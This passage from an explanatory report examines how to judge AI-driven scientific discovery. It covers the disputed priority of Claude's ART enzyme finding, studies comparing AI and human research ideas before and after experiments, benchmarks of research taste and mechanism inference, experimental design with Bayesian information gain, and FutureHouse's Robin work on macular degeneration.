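The test seems to support the sceptical reading better. Co-Scientist made a correct inference that nobody had published, but the material it was given pointed towards the answer. One success is also weak evidence of how often the system would succeed. Liakata notes that the test used so much computing power that other scientists would need Google's help to repeat it. A stronger test would use many unpublished results, with background written by someone who doesn't know the answers. It would also repeat each question without the most closely related paper, and give the same material to specialists and to a single language model.

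### The disputed enzyme discovery

In the gene-transfer case, everyone agreed that the Imperial team had the result first, but a claim Anthropic made in September 2026 led to a dispute over priority and leakage. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that the company's model Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Researchers first noticed CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists later turned into a gene-editing tool, as an unusual pattern of repeats in DNA.

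*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems involving reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent planned and did each task, another reviewed the work, and the agents could open new tasks. The search ran for 21.5 hours over 949 agent sessions. It recovered about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and produced 19 reports for people to read.

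An agent made the discovery during a side investigation, when it was reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme and wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". Before writing its report, it counted the repeats, checked whether any known system looked similar and searched the literature. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and a row of evenly spaced DNA repeats, and occurs mainly in phages. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026) reports that earlier studies had already identified the enzyme. The claim of novelty therefore concerns the repeats and the partner protein.

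Human scientists did the laboratory work and found that the cell's machinery copies the repeats into a set of distinct short RNAs. The same RNAs appear in published data on a phage that infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria. Fifteen minutes after infection, they accounted for up to 8% of the phage's RNA, according to Constantin. This suggests that the repeats do something, but nobody knows what. Anthropic's team has not shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on these RNAs, and there is no evidence that the system can edit genes.

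Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The team first found them in 2022 in jumbo phages, which have unusually large genomes, and called the systems "jumbotrons". It had known about the repeats for more than a year without publishing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026). Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that Mestre kept dissertation drafts and analyses of these systems in a private Claude account. He also told the Anadolu news agency that Claude could reach parts of his team's Google Drive and Slack messages through extensions. In the same interview, carried by Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026), he said the overlap involved the same genes in the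 same viruses, not just similar families of proteins.

Mestre is concerned that Anthropic used this information to train later models. He does not accuse the company of deliberately taking his work, and he says he cannot show that Claude used it. Anthropic replied that it was "not aware of any previously published work describing the ART system". According to Bot Mutiny, it also said that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its molecular biology team had no access to them.

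Mestre agrees that his team had not published, so the two sides do not disagree about the published record. If his account is right, ART was not new to everyone. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, partly supported him, telling *The New York Times* that "Many of us know about these systems." Outsiders cannot yet compare the two sets of findings in detail because the Copenhagen work remains unpublished.

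It is harder to settle whether ART was new to Claude. The overlap alone is weak evidence of leakage. The enzyme was already in the literature and the repeats lie beside its gene, so two groups that looked there could easily find the same pattern. A shared error or arbitrary choice that the DNA could not explain would be stronger evidence. Anthropic's statement, if correct, rules out the route that worries Mestre, but outsiders cannot check it. Even the full record of the search might not be enough, because it would show whether an agent had opened a document about the repeats, but not whether the training data had made the agent more likely to look for them.

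Mestre also objects to the word "autonomous". He told Sabah's interviewer that the prompt set a narrow biological problem and that experts had prepared the dataset in advance. Even if Claude had reached the result independently, he would call it AI-assisted research. Anthropic's technical report partly supports him. According to the report, the search ran without human intervention, but afterwards "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code", as Bot Mutiny quotes it. Four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists, as Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin told CNN.

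Other biologists questioned whether the finding amounts to a discovery. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article, cites a widely shared post by a biologist who argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and the real discovery is working out what it does. The CRISPR pioneer Feng Zhang, who reviewed the preprint, called the result "genuinely intriguing" and worth investigating further. Both views are reasonable at this stage, because CRISPR also began as an unexplained pattern and became important only after people worked out its function.

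### How to check a new proposal

The check starts with finding out when the model's training data ends, including any later rounds of training, and comparing that date with the idea's earliest appearance in a preprint, conference talk, thesis or patent. If the idea became public only after the cutoff, the model is unlikely to have learned it in training, though it may have found it through a web search. For an unpublished result, the relevant date is when someone first shared it with the AI company's systems, and the privacy settings at the time also matter. Recording the exact version of the model helps, because a company may replace it under the same name.

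The next step is to list everything the system could read during the run, including the prompt, uploaded papers, search results, notes from earlier runs and any connected drives or message accounts. Saving the documents the system opened lets the user check later whether one of them contained the answer. The user should also note who wrote the background and whether that person already knew the result. Mestre has asked AI companies for related safeguards, including explicit consent, a clear separation between training data and data a model reads while working, and controls that let researchers audit which connected services an agent can reach.

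The literature search should look for the mechanism as well as the wording. One way to do this is to rewrite the hypothesis as a chain of causes and effects, without its name or any technical terms, and then translate that chain into the vocabulary of neighbouring fields. In the gene-transfer case, a search for elements that steal tails could miss older work on "phenotypic mixing", the virologists' term for particles that carry one virus's genes and another virus's proteins. Once a search has found likely papers, a language model can help compare them with the hypothesis one step at a time. The models in Gupta and Pruthi's test were much better at this kind of comparison than at finding the papers.

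Finally, the user should ask specialists, preferably several from different laboratories, to find where the idea came from. Experts who were only asked to rate novelty missed the source of the "resonance graph" proposal. Specialists may also know of unpublished work that a search would not find. Shipman's comment suggests that Anthropic might have learned from a few conversations before the announcement that other groups knew about these systems. The people best able to judge an idea are often competitors who could use it, so a laboratory may want a confidentiality agreement first. If nobody recognises the idea, the accurate claim is that a search of certain sources up to a certain date found no earlier description of it.

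## Choosing which ideas deserve a test

An idea can be new and still not be worth an experiment. A laboratory with fifty proposals and money for three has to choose before it knows any results, so it relies on ratings from experts or on something like Co-Scientist's Elo scores. Those ratings help only if highly rated ideas tend to do better when someone tests them. Checking this is expensive because researchers also have to test poorly rated ideas, and the best-known direct attempt covers only 43 ideas.

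### Ratings before the experiment

That attempt began with a study of how experts rate untested ideas. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, asked 49 natural language processing researchers to each write one idea for a new way of prompting language models. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. It read related papers, produced 4,000 short ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. A language model then rewrote every proposal in the same style, so that the writing would not reveal its author. Finally, 79 experts reviewed the proposals without knowing where they came from.

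The experts gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a difference that held up in three statistical tests. The overall scores were much closer, at 4.85 for the AI ideas and 4.68 for the human ideas. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The human ideas were probably not the researchers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it at about the top 43% of their own past ideas. The reviewers also disagreed a lot. When the team split them into two groups and compared which ideas each group placed near the top or the bottom, the groups agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same measure gives 71.9% for papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference whose reviewers can see the results. The overall score mostly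 reflected how exciting an idea sounded, with a correlation of 0.85 for excitement and only 0.10 for feasibility.

### The same ideas after the experiment

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had 43 researchers carry out 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas from the first study. The researchers chose their topics, but the team assigned the ideas at random and did not reveal who had written them. The researchers could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours each and delivered code and a short paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the finished projects blind.

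| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before the experiments and lower on all four afterwards. Their scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure. The reversal is less certain, because the human ideas' final lead is not statistically significant when each idea counts as one data point. The lead is significant on most measures when each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but reviews of the same project are not independent.

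Some of the drop may be due to chance. The 24 AI ideas had averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for all the AI ideas in the first study. If they had happened to get generous reviewers, their scores would tend to fall the second time regardless of the experimental results. That could account for around half a point of the nearly 1.9-point drop.

The reviewers' comments suggest a more important cause. Before the experiments, some reviewers said they assumed the method would work. Afterwards they could see that a method barely beat a simple alternative, cost too much to run or lacked a comparison with earlier work. Six of the AI proposals also included scoring by human judges, such as native speakers of several languages, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving out those six ideas did not change the result.

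In this study, ideas' first scores mostly did not predict their second, which limits their use to a laboratory choosing what to test. The correlation between first and second overall scores was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. For excitement scores, the correlation among AI ideas was −0.32, so AI ideas rated more exciting at first tended to score somewhat lower the second time.

None of these correlations differs reliably from zero, but there are too few ideas to conclude that the ratings are worthless. For 24 ideas, a measured correlation of −0.09 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.3. The first ratings came from only two to four reviewers per idea, so they are too noisy to correlate strongly with anything. The second scores record only what experts thought of a four-page paper, and an idea's importance may take years to become clear.

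### What newer models have changed

Both studies used ideas from a model released in 2024, in a field where tests are cheap. *IdeaTaste* (2026) is a much larger comparison using current models. Six models read the literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with papers that the same research communities published in 2026. The proposals involved similar tasks and methods to the papers but rarely matched their concrete approaches. In blind reviews, experts found the AI proposals closest to the real papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success.

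This result does not show that models have become worse at proposing research since 2024, when experts expected AI ideas to work at least as well as human ones. *IdeaTaste* sets a higher standard because it compares AI ideas with those in published papers, which have usually held up in an experiment, while most of the human ideas in 2024 were improvised for the study.

Current models can predict the outcomes of experiments to some extent. In *rTaste* (2026), agents propose "minimum viable experiments", inexpensive tests of whether a research direction deserves a larger study. The agents' forecasts were more accurate than forecasts based only on how often such experiments succeed, but the agents were better at proposing experiments than at judging them. Their own reading and searching did not measurably improve the forecasts, and there was no evidence that an agent's preferred experiment was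 better than the first one it had written.

### Predicting what experts prefer

Carrying out research ideas takes so long that most studies of research judgement compare models with experts instead. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) did this for AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four of them read each proposal. They scored it alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

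The initial judgements were of little use as a standard, because researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs in which one researcher, after the discussion, was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. Researchers who had not taken part in the discussion agreed with the chosen answers an estimated 77% of the time.

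The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time. A model that guessed would average 50%, with a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) ≈ 0.052

so 60% is 0.10 / 0.052, or about 1.9 standard errors above chance. One guessing model would do that well about 3% of the time. With 19 models, however, the chance that at least one would do so is about 40%, assuming that their guesses are independent. The pairs also overlap, since a proposal can appear in up to ten of them, which makes the true uncertainty larger than the formula suggests. In Fable 5's favour, its score rose from 48% to 60% as it did more reasoning, and it improved by the same amount when it had to score each proposal separately.

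Being good at other tasks does not seem to make a model more likely to agree with researchers' preferences. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of agents, yet both scored near chance on TASTE.

One bias explains much of Fable 5's low score. Models tended to prefer whichever proposal answered the question more directly, although the instructions told them not to focus on that. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 chose correctly in 69% of the 74 pairs where the two proposals answered different questions. To average 60% overall, it must have been right in only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question. When the team removed the question, the models' accuracy on these 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Laboratories that use a model as a judge could also try removing the question.

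The 77% for humans measures how well researchers agree on the clearest cases after discussing them, and a typical researcher working alone would do worse. The researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and Baig and colleagues found that 17% of disagreements arose because somebody had misread the text. More substantial disagreements included the 23% in which researchers had different expectations about what would work and the 21% in which they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently.

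Those last disagreements are partly a matter of taste, and models' tastes seem to differ from people's. *TIGER* (2026) trained small models to imitate the preferences of individual raters: two people with PhD-level training and three language models. An imitation of one person predicted the other person's choices about 75% of the time. Imitations of the language models predicted the other language models' choices 76% to 91% of the time, but the two people's choices only 46% to 67% of the time. Two people are far too few to represent a field, but the result suggests that a second or third AI judge may mostly duplicate the first one's judgments.

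Nobody has carried out the proposals in TASTE, so it cannot show whether the experts chose well. SoundnessBench, which Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built from 1,099 real research proposals, has a similar limit because its labels come from reviewers' judgements. A model that matched experts perfectly on either test could do some of their reviewing, but it would also share their mistakes, such as assuming that an exciting method will work.

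### Inferring a mechanism from data

A hypothesis can also be scored against a known answer. MechHypoBench, Xie and colleagues' benchmark for testing hypotheses by what they predict, contains 300 tasks that pair mechanisms from 244 papers in 14 fields with 150 unrelated datasets. To fit a mechanism to a dataset, people first labelled the variables by their role in an experiment: the factor under study, the surrounding conditions, what happened beforehand and the stage of the process. In a chemical reaction, these might be an ingredient's concentration, the state of the catalyst's surface, the catalyst's earlier treatment and how far the reaction has progressed. The tasks leave out most of the original terminology so that an agent cannot simply recall the paper.

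The separate model that reads an agent's explanation gives probabilities that the outcome will rise, fall or stay the same when one condition changes. The first score is accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the most probable direction is the true one. The second is a loss, for which lower is better:

loss = −(1/n) Σ ln p(true direction)

Here n is the number of comparisons. The loss is 0.22 if the explanation leads the reader to give the true direction a probability of 0.8, and 2.30 if that probability is only 0.1, so confident mistakes increase the loss sharply. Giving each direction a probability of one third would produce a loss of 1.10.

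| Explanation given to the reader | Accuracy, easy tasks | Accuracy, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| True mechanism, with equations | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| True mechanism, in words | 87.6% | 82.9% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.6% | 49.3% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 with GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.2% | 43.8% |
| Mechanism from a different task | 38.1% | 39.9% |
| No explanation | 16.7% | 16.8% |

The hard tasks are those where looking at each variable separately gives mostly wrong predictions. Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, did best on both difficulty levels, but a library of scientific instructions raised its accuracy on hard tasks only to 50.8%. Agents running on other models did worse on the hard tasks than a mechanism borrowed from a different task. The borrowed mechanism makes definite predictions, and some are right by luck, but its confident errors gave it a loss of 3.15, worse than any agent's. Depending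 on the setup, the general agents also failed to give a valid answer in 11 to 86 of the 300 tasks. Each failure counted as no explanation, so the low scores reflect both poor explanations and unfinished work.

Workflows designed for science did not help. AI-Scientist-v2, a successor to The AI Scientist, scored about five points below Codex on the same model. On a subset of 40 tasks, AutoDiscovery scored 27.5% on the easy ones and 27.1% on the hard ones, compared with 47.1% and 35.8% for Codex, even though it called the model about 112 times per task. The comparison is somewhat unfair to both systems, because Xie and colleagues used only the idea-generating part of AI-Scientist-v2, and AutoDiscovery is designed to search for surprising results rather than write one complete explanation. Still, the results are a good reason to check that a specialised workflow beats a general agent on the same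 model before adopting it.

A further experiment suggests that the agents missed patterns in the data. When Xie and colleagues gave them summaries of how the outcome varied across conditions, accuracy rose by 10 points, even though the agents could have calculated those summaries themselves. Telling agents to keep careful notes of their findings added only about 2 points, presumably because notes don't help with a pattern the agent never noticed.

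### When several answers could be right

The same data can support more than one explanation, which is a problem for the simpler test of checking whether an agent reaches a paper's conclusion from its data. For example, the robot Adam's growth tests fitted two accounts of what the gene YIL033C does, and a test that used Adam's original conclusion as the answer key would mark the other account wrong. A model could also pass such a test by remembering the paper.

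MechHypoBench avoids much of this problem because a known mechanism produces the data and two explanations with the same consequences get the same score, even if they are worded differently. It can still be unfair when the visible data fit two mechanisms that differ only under the hidden conditions, because an agent that reasonably picks the wrong one loses points. Stating the uncertainty reduces the loss, but the agent gets no credit for proposing an experiment to tell the two apart, which is what a good scientist would do next.

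Tests of research judgement have the same difficulty. *IdeaTaste* scores models by how closely their proposals match later papers, so a good idea that nobody pursued earns nothing. Its expert reviews partly address this. Experts gave the worst ratings to proposals unlike any human paper, which suggests that most of these were weak rather than missed opportunities, but they rated them before any experiment had been run. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) records whether a model agrees with the original authors' choice of direction, consistently prefers another or keeps changing its choice, without assuming that the authors chose correctly. A laboratory can learn very little from a choice that keeps changing, but a consistent preference may be worth investigating.

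### The case against autonomous discovery

A laboratory might try to avoid these problems by asking many models for ideas and testing a varied selection. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested how much variety this would bring. They gave 12 models from four companies 102 papers, half about AI for materials science and half about biology. Each model wrote ten new hypotheses per paper and tried ten times to infer the paper's original hypothesis from a description of its experiments.

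The team converted each hypothesis into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared these lists using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction. For the materials papers, the average similarity was 0.72 between new hypotheses from one model and 0.64 between those from different companies' models. The figures for biology were 0.76 and 0.69. Hypotheses about different papers scored only 0.39 and 0.30, so the measure can detect differences.

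They also calculated the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct items a set contains:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities divided by the number of items. The score ranges from 1 for ten identical hypotheses to 10 for ten with nothing in common. Taking the ten hypotheses from ten different models instead of one raised the score only slightly, from 2.9 to 3.6 for the materials papers and from 2.6 to 3.1 for biology.

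This is useful evidence about variety, but the title makes a much larger claim. Bisht and colleagues give four reasons for it: AI steers research towards problems that are easy to measure, published papers leave out failed experiments and practical laboratory knowledge, training on people's preferences pushes models towards consensus, and benchmarks rarely include feedback from physical experiments. The experiment is relevant only to the third reason, and it is only partial evidence because it did not compare models before and after preference training. The similarity might come from the shared literature instead.

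The experiment also has no human comparison. Ten biologists who read the same paper might suggest similar next steps, particularly if they were also asked for one sentence addressing a gap identified in the paper. Other studies suggest that models are unusually repetitive. Gupta and Pruthi found that AI proposals varied less than human papers on the same topics, and in the 2024 study by Si and colleagues, only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas per topic were distinct. But similar ideas are not necessarily bad, and nobody tested whether this experiment's hypotheses were true. The similarity measure may also miss important differences, since "the drug raises survival" and "the drug lowers survival" use nearly the same words.

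Most importantly, each model in the experiment answered a single prompt, without searching the literature, criticising its own drafts or running an analysis, so the experiment did not test AI scientists. Bisht and colleagues reply that a critic can only choose among ideas the model has already produced. That is true of a simple ranking step, but an agent that sees new data may write hypotheses it would not otherwise have written.

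A study by Ríos-García and colleagues, which Bisht and colleagues cite, gives the title better support. It examined more than 25,000 agent runs and found that the agents ignored evidence in 68% of them and revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%. These are serious faults in a scientist, but the study covers particular agents and does not prove that better training could not correct them. One of Bisht and colleagues' own examples suggests that better training can help. In 2016, Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model on a laboratory's unpublished failed reactions, and its choices of reaction conditions succeeded more often than those of experienced chemists.

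The argument is also narrower than its title suggests. Bisht and colleagues exclude mathematics, where a proof assistant can quickly flag a system's errors, and they regard current systems as useful collaborators in the natural sciences. Their evidence supports keeping people involved in choosing problems and experiments for now, but does not show that language-model agents cannot work autonomously.

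### Using ratings to plan experiments

Ratings are more useful when judges answer a narrow question. In the studies by Si and colleagues, the overall score mixed an idea's appeal with its chance of success, and some reviewers took success for granted. A laboratory can instead ask each judge for the probability of a specific result, such as a drug reducing cell growth by at least 30%. It can then check the forecasts against the results and learn which judges to trust. Importance and cost need separate scores, because an unlikely idea may still be worth a cheap test if success would matter a lot.

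Researchers often learn more from a small pilot experiment than from another round of reviews. Pilots work best where they take little time or money, as in computing, and less well where even the first test needs months of work with animals or patients. In those fields it makes sense to put more effort into expert review, while treating the resulting ranking of ideas as a rough guide.

It also helps to test a few lower-ranked ideas. If a laboratory tests only the top ten of 100 hypotheses and four succeed, it cannot tell whether the ranking helped, because four in ten of the others might have succeeded too. Hit rates from laboratory tests of AI proposals often lack this comparison. Using two or three of the ten tests on hypotheses drawn at random from the rest of the list would provide it, although a laboratory would need to combine many such rounds to get a reliable estimate of the difference.

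## Designing an experiment that can prove a hypothesis wrong

Even a pilot experiment is worth running only if some possible result would count against the hypothesis. The hypothesis and its rivals must therefore predict different outcomes. Otherwise, a perfectly run experiment won't help researchers choose between them.

### What a good design needs

King calls the task of inventing such a test the novel-experiment problem. The system starts with a hypothesis, background knowledge, a list of available materials and a description of what the laboratory can do. From these it has to write a valid protocol whose possible outcomes would distinguish the hypothesis from the alternatives. This is harder than conventional experimental design, in which the researcher already knows what to change and measure and only has to decide on details such as controls and sample numbers. It is also harder than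 picking the best experiment from a list that people have drawn up, as Adam did with growth tests on yeast. According to King, every existing AI scientist still works within a set of actions that people have defined.

A system first has to find something observable that would differ depending on which hypothesis is true. It then needs an intervention and a measurement that would reveal the difference, and a sequence of physical steps that doesn't introduce another cause of the same result. The plan can't require a chemical the laboratory doesn't have or more precision than its instruments offer. Language models can help because they can read instrument manuals and published protocols, but King notes that they generally recombine the procedures they find there.

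Controls help to exclude other explanations. Suppose researchers add a drug to cells and measure whether the cells absorb more particles. Cells that get the same solvent and handling but no drug are a negative control, which shows how much cells absorb anyway. Cells that get a treatment already known to work are a positive control, which shows that the test can detect an increase. Researchers also need to repeat the test on separately prepared dishes to find out whether the effect recurs, because measuring one dish three times only shows how precise the instrument is.

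The design also needs a rule for interpreting failure, because without one the researchers can explain away every failure. Preferably, they write the rule down before they see the data. A drug may seem to have no effect because the hypothesis is false, or because the dose was too low, the drug had degraded or there were too few samples. If the positive control also fails, the run is not evidence against the hypothesis, and the next step is to find the fault. If the positive control works and the drug doesn't, the researchers should become less confident in the hypothesis.

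### How much a result should change a belief

Bayes' theorem shows why the rival's prediction matters so much. Suppose researchers give a hypothesis H a 20% chance of being true and its only rival, R, the other 80%. After a positive result, the probability of H is

P(H | positive) = P(positive | H) P(H) / [P(positive | H) P(H) + P(positive | R) P(R)]

If H has a prior probability of 20% and R has 80%, a positive result with probability 0.8 under H and 0.7 under R raises the probability of H to only 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.56), or 22%. If the result has probability 0.1 under R instead, the probability of H rises to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08), or 67%.

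| Chance of a positive result under H and R | Belief in H after a positive result | Belief in H after a negative result | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.7 | 22% | 14% | 0.006 bits |
| 0.8 and 0.1 | 67% | 5% | 0.28 bits |

Expected information gain is the average amount by which an experiment should reduce uncertainty. For hypotheses with probabilities pᵢ, the uncertainty is

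U = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

This equals 1 bit when two hypotheses are equally likely and 0 when one of them is certain. For an experiment with possible outcomes o, the expected information gain is

EIG = U(before) − Σ P(o) U(after o)

The uncertainty before either test is 0.72 bits. The first test should remove less than 1% of it on average and the second about 38%. Researchers can calculate these figures before running either test and use them to compare designs.

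The calculation assumes that the test works. If 30% of runs of the second test fail for technical reasons and look negative, a negative result lowers belief in H only to 11%, compared with 5% for a reliable test. Researchers could use a positive control to identify and exclude the failed runs, which would bring the figure back to 5%. The calculation also assumes that R is the only rival, and no formula can account for an explanation that researchers have not thought of.

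The most informative experiment may also be too expensive. King describes the ideal as the plan with the lowest expected total cost:

V(H) = min over e of [c(e) + Σ P(o | e, H) V(H after o)]

Here H is the set of hypotheses with their current probabilities, c(e) is the cost of experiment e, and V is the expected cost of settling the question from that point. V is zero once nobody needs to distinguish the remaining hypotheses. Finding the exact minimum takes too much computation for large problems, so programs use shortcuts, such as choosing the next experiment by its expected information gain. King reports that the first Robot Scientist, in 2004, chose experiments about as well as people did and much more efficiently than a program that picked at random or one that always took the cheapest.

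Searching for the best drug or reaction conditions has a different aim from testing a hypothesis. It favours experiments that are likely to succeed, which may reveal little about why the drug or conditions work. Robin's search for an eye drug was mostly of this kind.

### How Robin chose an assay and drugs

FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, built Robin from three existing agents. Crow writes short literature reviews, Falcon writes longer ones, and Finch analyses data. Ghareeb and Chang describe how Robin worked on dry age-related macular degeneration, given only the disease's name. Robin wrote questions about the disease, had Crow answer them from 151 papers, and proposed ten mechanisms that might cause the damage. For each mechanism, Crow wrote a report on a test in cultured cells that could measure whether a drug helps.

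A language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared the reports in pairs. Its instructions favoured tests that are simple, quick and biologically relevant and that measure a cell function directly. The winning proposal concerned the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells that supports the eye's light-sensing cells and engulfs and digests the fragments they shed, a process called phagocytosis. The layer does this less well in people with macular degeneration, so Robin suggested looking for drugs that increase phagocytosis.

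After a second review of about 400 papers, Robin proposed 30 existing drugs and Falcon evaluated each one. Claude then judged 300 of the 435 possible pairs, and a statistical model used the results to rank the drugs. Claude was instructed to prefer the drug with the "highest probability of successful experimental outcome" and the best prospects as a treatment. Another model had written these instructions from experts' comparisons. On average, 7.25 of Claude's top ten drugs were also in the experts' top ten, compared with about 3.3 by chance. When Claude saw the same pair again, it made the same choice 88% of the time, compared with 61% for the experts.

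These instructions make sense for finding a drug, but they don't favour experiments that could reveal a flaw in the underlying idea. A drug that other researchers have already shown to work in similar cells is likely to rank highly, but confirming its effect adds little information.

### The first experiment and its follow-up

FutureHouse's scientists tested the top five candidates on ARPE-19 cells, a standard line of human retinal pigment cells. They gave the cells a drug for an hour, added beads that glow once a cell has taken them into its acidic digestive compartment, and waited three hours. They then measured the glow of at least 4,000 individual cells per well. Control cells received only the solvent, a dye identified dead cells, and wells without beads showed the background signal. One of the five candidates, the protein MFGE8, also served as a positive control in microscope images.

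Robin had suggested using fragments of light-sensing cells, which the cells being tested clear away in the eye. The scientists instead used beads carrying material from *E. coli* because the beads were available. This was a reasonable substitute for a first screen, but a drug that makes cells take up more bacterial material may not help them clear the fragments that matter in the disease.

Finch found that a laboratory compound called Y-27632 increased phagocytosis, and a person who analysed the same data agreed. Y-27632 blocks ROCK, an enzyme that helps control the cell's internal skeleton. Robin then proposed RNA sequencing, which measures the activity of thousands of genes at once, to find out what else the compound does.

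The scientists repeated the phagocytosis experiment with Y-27632 and sequenced the RNA. Finch compared treated with untreated cells, using six samples in total. The compound changed the activity of genes involved in the cell's skeleton and in the recycling of its contents. A threefold increase in the activity of ABCA1, a gene for a pump that moves cholesterol and other fats out of the cell, attracted the most interest. The adjusted p-value was 2.13 × 10⁻⁸³, so the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. ABCA1 is important for healthy retinal pigment cells, and a related gene, ABCA4, was already a target for treating macular degeneration.

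The comparison can't show what the extra ABCA1 does. It might help the cells engulf more, it might be a response to having engulfed more, or it might be a separate effect of the drug. All three explanations predict the increase, as in the weak test in the table. Ghareeb and Chang acknowledge part of this problem, saying further work must establish whether the changes are specific to Y-27632 or follow from any treatment that greatly increases phagocytosis. To separate the explanations, researchers could give cells the drug while blocking ABCA1. If phagocytosis still rose by the same amount, ABCA1 would not be the cause of the rise. Giving cells the drug without beads would show whether ABCA1 increases when there is nothing to engulf.

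### Ripasudil and KL001

Robin used the first results to propose new drugs, and the scientists tested ten of them. Finch's analysis ranked ripasudil first. Ripasudil also blocks ROCK, and doctors in Japan already use it to treat glaucoma, so there is evidence about its safety in the eye. According to Finch's analysis, it increased phagocytosis to 7.5 times the level in the solvent controls, but the human analysis of the same experiment found an increase to only 1.75 times.

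Both analyses found that the drug works in this assay, but one found an increase of 75% and the other 650%. Unlike Finch, the analyst subtracted the background signal measured in wells without beads. That signal was minimal, so subtracting it probably doesn't explain the gap. Until someone finds the cause, the lower figure is safer to use. Clinical Laboratory International, a trade magazine, reports that human analysts confirmed Finch's conclusions, but in the preprint they confirmed the direction of the effect and not its size.

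The preprint also reports that ripasudil outperformed Y-27632. But the scientists used each drug at the highest concentration they found in the literature, 100 micromolar for ripasudil and 20 micromolar for Y-27632, so the difference might reflect the dose. Ghareeb and Chang agree that a definitive comparison needs more doses and longer exposure.

The 2025 preprint lists KL001, an experimental compound that acts on the cell's daily clock, among the compounds tested at 50 micromolar, but does not discuss its effect. When *Nature* published the study in May 2026, FutureHouse highlighted Robin's proposal that KL001 could increase phagocytosis by changing the cells' daily rhythm. In a note on the *Nature* paper, Ghareeb writes that nobody had used KL001 in humans or proposed it for macular degeneration, and that to the team's knowledge the mechanism was new too. The note also reports validation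 in human retinal pigment stem cells, which are closer to the tissue in a patient's eye than a long-established cell line is. It gives no effect sizes, so readers can't tell from it whether KL001 works better than ripasudil.

### What people did

Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, wrote that "the intellectual framework was entirely AI-driven" and that people carried out the physical experiments. They submitted the paper two and a half months after they had the idea of building Robin.

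The preprint shows that people did more than laboratory work. They chose the disease, replaced the cell fragments with beads, turned Robin's outlines into usable protocols and did the first steps of processing the RNA data. They also gave Finch detailed instructions for the phagocytosis data on which control wells to use, how to exclude dead cells and clumps, when to correct for differences between plates and which statistical test to consider. Ghareeb and Chang say that Finch relies heavily on such instructions from experts. Some of these contributions were intellectual decisions, and a poor choice could have changed the result.

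Robin was also less flexible than the word "agent" suggests. It almost always called its tools in the same order, so the team rewrote it as a fixed sequence of steps. Robin still chose the mechanism, the type of assay, the candidate drugs and the follow-up experiment, which is a large part of the scientific work. The evidence fits the later description in Nature Asia, that a scientist would always be in the loop, better than the claim about an entirely AI-driven framework.

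### Was the idea obvious?

Critics soon pointed out that other researchers had already proposed ROCK inhibitors for macular degeneration. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, searched for earlier work after reading the preprint and said that "anyone in the field would have known about this being a meaningful hypothesis" (Tran, *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*).

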